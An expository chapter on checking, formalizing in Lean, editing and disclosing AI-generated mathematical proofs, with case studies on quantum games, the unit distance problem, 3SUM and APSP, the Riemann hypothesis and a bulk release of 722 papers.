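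The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some strategy wins all n rounds with too high a probability ϑ. Lemma 3.1 then gives a small set D of rounds. When the players win every round in D, their probability of winning each remaining round averages at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance. The rest of the proof turns this into a strategy that wins the single game more often than is possible.

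Write W_i for winning round i, W̄_i (with a bar) for losing it, and W_D for winning every round in D. The set D starts empty, and the lemma adds rounds to it for as long as

(1/(n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄_i | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds outside D. The left side is the average chance of losing a remaining round. If it is above δ, at least one remaining round has a chance of loss above δ. Adding that round to D multiplies the probability of W_D by less than 1 − δ, which is at most e^(−δ). After k additions, the probability of W_D is therefore at most e^(−δk). It also never falls below ϑ, because players who win every round win the rounds in D. So k is at most log(1/ϑ)/δ, which the lemma assumes is less than n, and the process stops with some rounds left over. When it stops, the average chance of losing one of them is at most δ, as required.

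In August 2026, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki published an audit of the chapter, claiming that this condition was reversed. In the formula they criticized, the process continued while the average chance of *winning* a remaining round was above δ. They withdrew the objection in a revised version on 25 August because software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar over W_i (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*).

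The objection would have been correct if the manuscript had contained the altered formula. Suppose the players win each of 100 rounds independently with probability 0.9, and δ is 0.2. The average chance of losing a round is 0.1, so the correct process stops at once, with D empty. The altered process uses the 0.9 chance of winning instead and keeps adding rounds until none are left, although the lemma bounds the size of D by 52. Restoring the bar repairs the formula, and the typeset manuscript had the bar all along, so any account that still lists this as an error in the chapter is out of date.

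The Lean certificate could not have settled the dispute by itself. OpenAI's repository indexes the main results, not intermediate lemmas, so a reader has to search the Lean files for Lemma 3.1 and compare the two statements to find out whether Lean checked it as printed. A formal proof may also differ from the paper's proof, so a printed lemma can be false even when the formal theorem is true. The short argument above is enough to settle the dispute over Lemma 3.1.

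A reader whose objection depends on a sign, a bar or an index should therefore look at the typeset page before reporting it. Models that review extracted text can make the same mistake. Comparing a suspicious formula with its purpose also helps. Lemma 3.1 states that the players usually win the remaining rounds, so its author cannot have meant a process that continues because they usually win.

### How much the human reviews covered

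The Sienickis' project collected 18 assessments of individual chapters, covering all ten. None reports a confirmed, unresolved error in a main result. This is good evidence, but much weaker than 18 independent verifications would be. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had one assessment each, and some reviewers accepted estimates without rederiving them. The Sienickis also wrote part of the record they summarized, including the withdrawn objection.

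Two reviewers disagreed about Chapter 8, which proves a sharp bound on the volume of certain convex bodies. One recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found a false step. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, an unresolved gap and an omitted routine derivation. This distinction is useful in any referee's report, because a step the referee could not check calls for a different response from one that is wrong.

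Checking a proof by reading it takes the time of experts who are hard to replace. Henry Yuen proved the strongest earlier theorem for general quantum games in 2016, and Chapter 6 starts from that work. The day after the release, Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, guessed that checking all the calculations might take an afternoon, but said he would still not know why the approach made sense or what else it could prove. He complained that the chapter elaborates on "boilerplate" and then, in Section 4, introduces its crucial step, a transformation that aligns the players' quantum states, without drawing attention to it. The chapter's abstract names the new estimate, so a reader knows roughly where to look, but the idea behind the estimate comes much later.

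Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, partly because OpenAI had reportedly formalized it in Lean. He added that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

### Reviews by AI models

The simplest model review is to give a model the whole proof and ask it to find errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by first having the model rewrite the proof as short modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and its argument in ordinary mathematical language. The model then checks the modules one at a time, and a final step filters out objections that aren't serious enough to report.

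In one of their examples, a model's solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set of numbers cannot contain both d and −d, but later used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. This change is easy to miss in a long proof, but much easier to see when a module's assumptions have to be written out exactly.

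To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues used the referees' reports from First Proof's June round. They left out one system, presumably Momus, whose answers had many errors each. They kept an answer only if its referees all considered it essentially flawless or all thought it needed major revisions. This left 16 answers, three correct and 13 flawed, with 24 errors in total. To get credit for finding an error, a reviewer had to explain what was wrong.

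The table gives the results for one run of GPT-5.5. Recall is the share of known errors that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Module by module | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The model found about 13 of the 24 errors when it read the whole proof and about 16 when it worked through the proof in modules, with four or five false alarms either way. More runs raised the module method's recall to 0.71, or about 17 errors, but barely helped whole-proof reading. Running the same model again therefore seems to be a poor substitute for using a different reviewer.

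These figures are too uncertain to use as error rates. If the 24 errors were a random sample, finding 16 would be consistent with a true recall of about 45% to 84%. The module method's advantage is only three errors. Three correct proofs are also too few to estimate reliably how often a model rejects correct work. A reviewer that wrongly rejected half of all correct proofs would still have a one-in-eight chance of accepting all three.

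The test also kept only the answers on which the referees agreed, which left out most of the borderline ones, where a second opinion would be most useful. If the omitted system was Momus, the remaining answers all came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro or harnesses that relied mainly on it. GPT-5.5 then merged the referees' comments into a list of errors, reviewed the proofs and judged whether its own objections matched the list. Its score could be too low if it overlooked the same errors as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, or too high if it was lenient in judging its own objections.

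Even so, the results suggest that a specific objection in a model's report is worth investigating, since about three in four were real. A report that finds no errors is much weaker evidence. If half of all such proofs contain one serious error, and a model finds 66% of these errors and never raises a false alarm, a proof that it passes still has about a one-in-four chance of containing an error.

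Barkallah and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 papers posted between 2023 and 2025. Each paper had a flawed theorem or lemma that was later named in a revision comment. Both methods missed about 40% of the 109 known errors, even after eight runs per paper. On competition problems, the same model found about 90% of errors.

The model also reported several errors per paper that were not on the list. Some may have been real, because the list contains only the mistakes that the authors had disclosed. *KAPPA* (2026), a study of model agents that check statistics papers with Lean, found real errors that were missing from an answer key. In a paper with one listed error, the agents recorded issues with eight of 12 results, and the researchers checked each issue by hand. For example, the paper's definitions required a random quantity to be positive, but three later results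 omitted this condition and so fail when the quantity is always zero. The journal version fixed two of the three. These are small slips, but a benchmark that listed only the original error would have counted reports of them as false alarms.

### What a Lean certificate settles

Even when Lean's kernel has accepted a formal proof, the reader still needs to know what the proof assumes and what theorem it proves.

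The "Ten advances" repository makes both questions easier to answer. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), it contains a file, formalization.yaml, that lists 12 main results. For each one, the file gives the name of the formal theorem, its location and the axioms it uses. There are three things to look for before reading the theorems:

- **Placeholders.** In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and everything built on it remains unproved. The ten main files contain none. The repository does have some in a separate folder of challenge files, where they are deliberate, because those files state the theorems for an independent checker.
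- **Axioms.** An author can declare a new axiom, and in the worst case the axiom could be the theorem itself. The command "#print axioms" lists everything that a theorem assumes. The repository declares only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Shortcuts.** A command called native_decide hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so the reader has to trust much more software. The main files do not use it.

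These checks are quick and mechanical. Statement matching takes longer because a person has to compare the meaning of two texts. noze points out that a reader has 12 statements to compare instead of 249 pages to check. But the reader must also check any definitions used in those statements that are not already in a well-tested library.

The main theorem of Chapter 6 is a good example. It says that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every finite game G with ω\*(G) = 1 − ε < 1 and every n ≥ 1,

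ω\*(Gⁿ) ≤ exp(−c · ε¹³ · n / (ε + log(|A||B|))).

Here ω\* is the highest winning probability that entangled players can reach or approach, Gⁿ is the game repeated n times, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of possible answers for the two players. The table lists some hypothetical mismatches, each of which could lead Lean to accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

| Part of the theorem | What the formal version must say | What a mismatch would do |
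|---|---|---|
| The constant | One c works for all games | If c could depend on the game, the theorem would still give exponential decay but would lose the explicit rate |
| The questions | The two players' questions may be correlated | If they had to be independent, the theorem would cover only a case that others had already settled |
| The strategies | Players may use all their questions to answer each round | If they had to play each round separately, the theorem would be almost trivial |
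| The repeated game | Players must win every round | If winning most rounds were enough, the theorem would be about a different game |

The repository lists all 12 results as "agent-reviewed", so at release the file recorded a review by AI agents and none by people. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an OpenAI model had also produced both the arguments and the formal versions. Agents may well find mismatches between a formal statement and the original, and programs that score how well the two match can save reviewers time. But according to *From Solvers to Research*, a high score does not establish that they are equivalent.

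Sienicki and Sienicki also recommend comparing the theorem in the paper with the achievement its authors announce. Chapter 4 is about Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. Two different groups with the same algebra are enough to disprove it, and OpenAI's theorem provides infinitely many. Shuoxing Zhou independently found such a pair, with help from another OpenAI model. Zhou's result confirms that the conjecture is false, but it does not confirm the stronger theorem in the chapter.

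Lean also does not check bibliographies. The repository builds on formal work on sphere packing from two earlier projects. It credits both and records that OpenAI contacted their authors. This is good practice, but it does not address the complaint that the printed chapter omitted a 2016 paper.

### When the printed and formal proofs differ

Formalization can expose errors that readers have missed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports one in a published proof behind a major result about entangled players. The theorem as printed requires a parameter k to be at least md, where m and d are other parameters, but a later step needs k to be at least 400md. If m is 3 and d is 2, the printed condition allows k = 6, but the proof needs k to be at least 2,400.

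The cause was a typographical error. The formal theorem reaches the same conclusion under the stronger condition, so it does not verify the theorem as printed. Someone who wants to use the result with k = 6 cannot rely on the Lean proof. After formalizing an argument, an author should therefore correct the paper to match, because readers may otherwise trust a condition that the Lean proof does not cover.

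A formal proof can also be sound when nobody can check the printed one. One reviewer of Chapter 8 thought that its printed argument needed major revisions, although the repository lists a complete formal proof of the main result. If the formal statement matches the printed one, the theorem is true, but the reviewer's questions about the printed argument remain unanswered. A journal could reasonably ask for major revisions without doubting the theorem.

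Formalization is also useful when it fails. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a 60-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that a reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be correct and suggested formalizing it with AI coding agents. Fukui, who had never written any Lean, spent months on the formalization.

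Lean accepted large parts of the argument but not the general step. The paper had shown that certain polynomials are not perfect squares, but its argument required the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, the polynomial t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number.

To finish the formal proof, Fukui had to write the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and then saw that the paper did not prove it. Lean did not point out this mistake as a referee would have, but it did verify that the theorem would follow from the hypothesis. Anyone who continues the work can now start from one precise claim instead of reading all 60 pages.

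The effort required for formalization varies widely. The "Ten advances" repository records a running time of one week. Fukui reports that in September 2026 Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely by itself, in 11 days and more than 13 million lines. Most of the remaining human work is checking what the formal theorem means, which takes far less time if other people have already agreed on the statement.

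### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. Alpöge left the proof out of the note because, he said, he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous, unreadable document.

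Checking the formal proof took about a day. Dozens of people rebuilt it on their own computers. Andrew Sutherland, the editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, compiled every file, listed the axioms of the five final theorems and ran an independently written kernel on the proof. On 21 November the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Using several checkers reduces the risk from bugs like those models have found in Lean's kernel, because a defective proof would have to exploit a bug in every checker.

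The statement was easier to trust than the 12 statements in "Ten advances", because mathematicians had written it before this proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the formal version in a refereed journal 16 months earlier. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one already in Mathlib.

Even an expert's formal statement can have a hidden problem. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. According to Fukui, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on this value, which nobody had deliberately chosen. If the value had been zero, s = 1 would have counted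 as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

Sutherland also tested the meaning of the statement in another way, by connecting it to inequalities that do not mention zeros. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, says that for every whole number n ≥ 1,

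σ(n) ≤ H_n + e^(H_n) · log(H_n),

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. This inequality holds for every n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. A reader can therefore check that Lean proved the inequality, which involves only elementary definitions, without having to trust the formal definition of the zeta function. Authors of other formal proofs could use the same method by deriving a familiar consequence that would be unlikely to follow from a faulty statement.

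Fukui divides a referee's work into five tasks. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean and the other checkers took over one of them and helped with another.

| Referee's task | What happened in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Correctness: does every step follow? | Lean's kernel and the other checkers settled this for the formal proof |
| Fidelity: is this the theorem that the author claims? | People had fixed the statement in advance, and people using comparison tools confirmed the match |
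| Significance: does the result matter? | The problem was already famous |
| Understanding: can others follow the proof and use its ideas? | This work had barely begun |
| Credit: who deserves recognition? | This remained open, since Alpöge credits Claude with a decisive choice in the proof |

By 25 November a rewrite had cut the formal proof to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it derived the central inequality from 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before anyone had written a full explanation of why. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals.

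Fukui concludes that for problems like this one, referees no longer need to check whether a proof is correct. The November case supports this for the formal proof, but few papers have the same advantages. Most new theorems are not in Mathlib before someone proves them, so their authors choose both the formal statement and the definitions. When the same model writes the paper, the proof and the formal statement, a referee should begin by checking the formal statement.

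## Editing machine output into a readable paper

People may have picked an AI-generated proof out of several attempts, fixed its typesetting or replaced part of its argument before a referee receives it. The table lists seven levels of such work, from lightest to heaviest. At the last level, mathematicians write a companion paper that re-explains the proof, simplifies it or places it in context.

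| Level | What it can repair | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting among attempts | Keeps failed attempts out of print | The editor picks the most persuasive attempt, and readers never learn how many failed |
| Formatting | Layout, typesetting, style of references | A lost symbol changes a formula |
| Asking for clarification | Skipped steps and vague passages | The model invents a justification, or the question gives away the missing idea |
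| Adding references | Missing credit, steps without support | The new source proves less than the paper needs |
| Restructuring | A confusing order, a buried main idea | A lemma loses one of its conditions on the way to its new place |
| Simplifying the proof | Needless steps and machinery | The new argument contains a new error, or proves a weaker result |
| Writing a companion paper | Lack of explanation and context | Experts check the companion's proof and leave the original unchecked |

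Heavier editing requires more checking afterwards. If an editor only reformats the text, comparing it with the original is enough. Simplifying a proof produces a new proof, so earlier checks of the old one don't cover it.

### Two companies, ten problems

Two kinds of light editing can be compared in the first batch of First Proof, from February 2026. Later rules excluded human help, but Abouzaid and colleagues enforced no rules for this batch, so each company decided how much its staff could do.

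According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company used an internal model that was still in training, and staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

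None of this caught the error in the answer to Problem 2, which OpenAI at first thought was probably correct. OpenAI still thought five other answers had a high chance of being right. The announcement describes the kinds of help but does not say which answers received which kind. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts, but these only "aim to simulate" the actual exchanges.

Google DeepMind set itself a stricter rule for Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the problems unchanged and never replied to the system, even to ask what a passage meant. But they ran two versions, A and B, and chose a preferred answer for each problem, partly using their own expertise.

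Both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Most of the experts consulted accepted four of A's answers and five of B's, and each of the six problems had an accepted answer from at least one version. *RMA* (2026) reports that in a later blind grading of the six released answers, experts judged five correct and one inconclusive.

Choosing among more attempts can have a much larger effect. If a system solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and experts can always recognize a correct proof, picking the best of five attempts raises the success rate to 83%. In practice, experts make mistakes. Before the deadline, Google's team thought B's answer to Problem 7 was probably wrong, but later found that it was correct. Three experts had quickly approved A's answer to Problem 8, but after a closer reading the team downgraded it to "inadequate".

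### An automatic editor

Google's team also automated some of the editing. They used a fixed prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think review each answer, classify it as correct, wrong or fixable, and write a complete corrected version if it was fixable. The model filtered out one answer to Problem 3 as wrong and rewrote A's answers to Problems 5 and 7.

Experts accepted the answer to Problem 5, but the answer to Problem 7 had a critical flaw. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule requires. The prompt had asked for a proof fit for a peer-reviewed journal. Rewriting a wrong proof in that style can make it look more trustworthy without correcting its errors.

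The automatic review also missed a fault that it was supposed to look for. The prompt asked for a careful check that every citation gave a precise statement number. A's answer to Problem 2 passed as correct, with no changes, although two of its citations gave only the authors, title and year. Feng and colleagues published the original output along with the corrections it needed:

| Citation in the original output | Correction |
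|---|---|
| Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, *Rankin–Selberg Convolutions*, 1983 | Cite (2.2) of that paper |
| Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, *Conducteur des représentations du groupe linéaire*, 1981 | Cite Théorème (5.1) of that paper |

They call the solution flawless apart from these points. The two corrections add only a few characters, but without them readers would have to search two technical papers for the right result.

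### When a question is also a hint

Google's rule against asking questions mattered most on Problem 8. Seven experts read B's answer and essentially agreed about the mathematics. None reported an error, but most found parts vague or sketchy. Five still counted it as correct, and two called it incomplete. An editor would normally have asked the author to fill in the sketchy steps, as OpenAI did with some of its own answers. The two companies' totals, at least five for OpenAI and six for Google, are therefore a poor way to compare their models.

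Feng and colleagues think a proof could still be the model's own work after someone has asked it for more detail, provided that the full exchange is public and the questions contain no mathematical ideas. They add that, for problems this hard, it takes an expert to know which step to ask about. In the imaginary manuscript on Mantel's theorem, "Please explain the second paragraph" reveals little about the proof, while "Why can't a third dot have lines to both dots in the pair?" points to the central idea. An editor should therefore keep the exact wording of every question.

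### The unit distance proof and its companion

The unit distance result suggests that editing can be more than presentation, even when the original proof is right. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, called it "completely valid" and also said that people had improved it significantly.

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε > 0. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solicited a companion paper from outside mathematicians. That paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a "somewhat simplified,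 and somewhat generalized" proof, followed by individual comments from the nine mathematicians.

The construction uses number fields, number systems that extend the fractions. One example is the set of all numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions and i is the square root of −1. Some elements of such a field have absolute value 1, and each is a step of length 1 in the plane. A set of points with many such steps between them has many pairs at distance 1. The proof uses fields of growing degree 2f, each of which must contain at least u^f suitable steps, for a large enough constant u. How large u must be depends on the field's root discriminant, a measure of its complexity.

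Certain primes, which are said to split completely in the field, supply the steps. With t such primes, each used with exponent k, the number of steps is at least

(k + 1)^(tf) / h,

where h is the field's class number, which the root discriminant keeps under control. The model set k = 1 and used many primes, so the factor to enlarge was 2^t. This required a delicate balance, because making more primes split tends to require a field with a larger root discriminant, which in turn calls for more steps.

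After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin suggested using one prime and a large exponent k. If the proof needs a factor of 1,000, the model's method requires ten primes, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while Sawin's requires one prime and k = 999. The root discriminant stays below a fixed limit as k grows, so the proof doesn't have to balance the two.

The model had used a weaker version of an argument by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose published theorem provides infinitely many split primes. Alon and colleagues conclude that the model's argument was "unnecessarily subtle", because this theorem supplies enough primes without the balancing. A better literature search would have simplified the proof and improved its attributions.

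The original did not properly cite closely related work, but the companion's abstract says the argument relies crucially on ideas that may be attributed to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Golod and Shafarevich, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

Editing changed the proof and its credits, even though the original was correct. It also made the result easier to check. Victor Wang, who co-wrote the companion, thought that verification went smoothly partly because the digested argument fitted into a few pages. The participants might have been less willing to check the details of a longer text.

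A simpler proof can give a weaker result. The companion's example gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which disproves the conjecture, but the extra factor reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) then raised the exponent to 1.014, for which 22 digits are enough. Editors who choose a simple version should tell readers if a stronger one is available.

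### The 3SUM and shortest-paths paper

In October 2026, the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a much more heavily edited version of a machine's work. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps. For decades nobody had reduced either exponent, and researchers had built a theory of which problems are hard on the assumption that nobody could. The paper reduces the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

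An Anthropic employee asked an internal Anthropic model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the paper's central algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic then shared the result with the two authors under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. A section at the end of the paper explains what they did with the result.

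| Part of the work | What the model supplied | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| Central algorithm | Essentially the algorithm in the paper | Rewrote the presentation and changed the numerical parameters |
| Route from the algorithm to 3SUM and APSP | A different reduction, meaning a way to turn one problem into another | Used known reductions instead, some of them slightly modified |
| Data structure | Not part of the algorithm that Anthropic shared | Derived it and used it to refute three related conjectures in some cases |
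| Variants with slightly better exponents | Generated with Claude during the project | Left them out as much more complicated |

The second row is another case in which editing changed both the argument and its credits. Readers of the published paper can see that the result depends on years of work by people who designed these reductions to show that problems were hard. Keeping the model's argument would have made that connection less clear. Some of the known reductions are by Vassilevska Williams and colleagues. Experts know their own work best, so it makes sense for someone else to check the credits that an editor adds.

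The exponent for APSP is also partly an editorial choice. The paper first solves an intermediate problem in n^2.9983 steps, which lowers the exponent by 0.0017 from 3. The route from there to APSP keeps only a third of that saving, which gives 2.9995. In a footnote, Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe a route that keeps all of it and would give about 2.9983, so 2.9995 is not the best exponent the model's idea can yield. They preferred the route to 2.9995 because it is simpler to present.

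Anthropic formalized the main results in Lean after the authors had finished writing. This is the right order, because the formal proof then covers the theorems as edited. The formalized results include 3SUM and APSP for whole numbers, but not the data structure or the three refuted conjectures, which the authors added themselves. Readers need to check those parts in another way.

### How hidden editing misleads

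Editing can make a model look like a better writer than it is. In a footnote on the first page of the unit distance companion paper, Alon and colleagues disclose that "AI proof" refers throughout to a file that the model generated in one attempt and that people then refined with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Later in the paper, Arul Shankar praises the proof as "quite well written up". That may be fair to the file, but it is weak evidence of how well the model writes unaided.

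Edited reasoning can also mislead. Shankar noticed that most of the model's chain of thought went into looking for a counterexample, and took this as a sign of good intuition or a willingness to try long shots. But outside experts saw only an edited version, according to Natural 20, a newsletter citing Scientific American. If the editing removed many failed attempts to prove the conjecture, it would partly explain why the search for a counterexample took up so much of what Shankar read.

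Moshkovitz found the hastily written manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture almost unreadable, yet Claude reportedly produced a better-written version on request. People who judged the model by the released text would have underestimated how clearly an AI system could present the proof. Specialists might also have dismissed a sound argument because it was poorly presented.

Readers of the "Ten advances" cannot tell whether the editing makes the model's writing look better or worse than it was. OpenAI says that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, but it does not say what they changed. Henry Yuen complained that the chapter on quantum games did not emphasize its crucial step. The model may have failed to emphasize it, or an editor may have cut an explanation. Either the model or an editor could also have left out the credit to Cohn and Miller. The published narrative, which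 a model wrote afterwards, does not show who was responsible in either case.

It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the problems. Willison noted on the day of the release that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI's cost estimate of roughly $2,000 covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions.

In the same announcement, OpenAI argues that attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced", and that claiming human authorship of a machine's proof would misrepresent what happened. This is a good principle, but it applies equally to human work on a machine's manuscript.

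The label "human write-up" can also mislead. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is one person's explanation of a proof that an AI system produced in Lean. Its author discloses that ChatGPT wrote "a large fraction of the words", which readers would probably otherwise have credited to him. He says he checked everything by hand to about the standard he would want for a journal submission.

This history matters to people who want to judge what AI systems can do or decide who deserves credit. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true mostly needs a correct final version and a record of who checked it.

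### An order of work for editors

The following order puts the decisions most likely to change the mathematics first, so that editors don't waste time polishing a lemma they later delete.

1. Save the original output, the prompts and the number of attempts before changing anything.
2. Check the hardest step. If it is unclear, ask the model to expand it, keep a copy of the exchange, and treat the new explanation as an unchecked proof.
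3. Search for earlier work. A known theorem may replace part of the argument, as in the unit distance and 3SUM papers.
4. Simplify the mathematics, and note anything that the simpler version gives up.
5. Restructure the paper so that it passes the five checks for legibility.
6. Format the paper, then compare every displayed formula with the version it came from.
7. Ask someone who did not do the editing to read the final text. They should also check the references again, because a new step may need a source that the old one did not. If there is a formal proof, compare its statement with the final theorem.

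If the original manuscript is already public and other people cite it, publishing a companion paper is usually better than replacing the manuscript without notice. The companion should state near the beginning how its proof differs from the original and whether anyone has checked the original too.

### A model disclosure statement

Two of these cases are good examples to follow. Feng and colleagues print a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short list of every prompt and response with a link to the full text. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe what they received and what they changed. A good statement includes both the list and the description, and separates changes to the mathematics or the credits from changes to the wording.

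The example below is for the imaginary manuscript on Mantel's theorem, with the faults it had at the start.

> We gave [model and version] the statement of the theorem on [date], with no hints, and ran it five times. Three attempts contained serious errors, and we chose the shorter of the other two. We did not try the model on any other problem. The model wrote the first draft, including the idea of removing the dots in pairs. We then asked it why no third dot can have lines to both dots in a pair, and it added the explanation in the second paragraph. We changed the mathematics only by adding the case n = 1, which the draft had omitted. We removed a citation to an article that does not exist, and added credits to Mantel and to [textbook], whose argument and notation the draft follows. We found the textbook by searching for the key step, and do not know whether the model had used it. We cut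 a page of routine algebra and wrote the introduction. [Name], who did not edit the paper, read the final proof in full and opened every source. Nobody has formalized the proof. The prompts, all five outputs and a marked-up comparison with this version are at [link]. We take responsibility for the whole paper.

Routine copy-editing can be described in a sentence at most. Authors who received a proof from a company may not know how many attempts the company made or how many other problems it tried first. They should say so, because otherwise readers may assume that the first attempt succeeded.

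## Releasing papers in bulk and correcting them

An author with one manuscript can write a disclosure statement like this in an afternoon, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once on 6 October 2026. Errors then became public, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day.

### The October release

On 21 September, two weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, 39 days before the 722 manuscripts appeared.

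*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. A family usually concerns one problem, though some cover two related conjectures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family counts as one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and special cases for another 27%. By those figures, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000.

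OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Constantin notes two exceptions to the standard procedure. One is the paper on the zeros of the zeta function, which a person edited for readability. The other is the paper that proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a class of spaces called CM abelian varieties.

OpenAI did not present all 722 papers as verified. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI promised to fix problems quickly and to keep every earlier version public. The warning covered more than half of the release, and in it OpenAI did not say which of those papers anyone had checked.

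### Two figures for Lean coverage

Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, gave a figure of about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. The first figure appears to be a share of the 372 problems, or about 156, while the second is a share of the 722 papers, or about 325.

The share of problems with Lean proofs can differ from the share of papers with them, even if nothing changed between the two counts. Suppose one problem has three papers, all with Lean proofs, and another has one paper without a Lean proof. Half of the problems then have Lean proofs, but three-quarters of the papers do. OpenAI also promised to add formalizations after the release, which could account for some of the difference.

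Leech and colleagues also use the figure of 45%, but theirs is unrelated to Lean. It is the share of problems that the model had solved, according to an earlier OpenAI announcement.

When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so neither Lean figure is the share of papers that a reader can take as proved. The lack of a Lean proof also doesn't mean that a paper is wrong, since some fields are much harder to formalize than others.

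### One wrong sign and three withdrawn papers

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three claimed to prove that Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces are "algebraic", a result that would settle a case of the Hodge conjecture.

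The manuscript had recorded a sign as +1 when it should have been −1. The argument needed a certain count to be zero, and with the correct sign it was not. For a much simpler example, suppose a proof needs 1 − s to be zero, where s is a sign that the author worked out earlier. The proof works if s is +1, but if s is −1, then 1 − s is 2, and no small adjustment will make it zero.

Errors like this are easy to miss because the wrong sign gives the answer the author wants. A reader who sees two terms cancel where the proof needs them to has little reason to recompute the sign. Such a sign is therefore worth recomputing without looking at the paper's calculation, or testing in the smallest case. Lean would have rejected the cancellation in a formal version of the proof.

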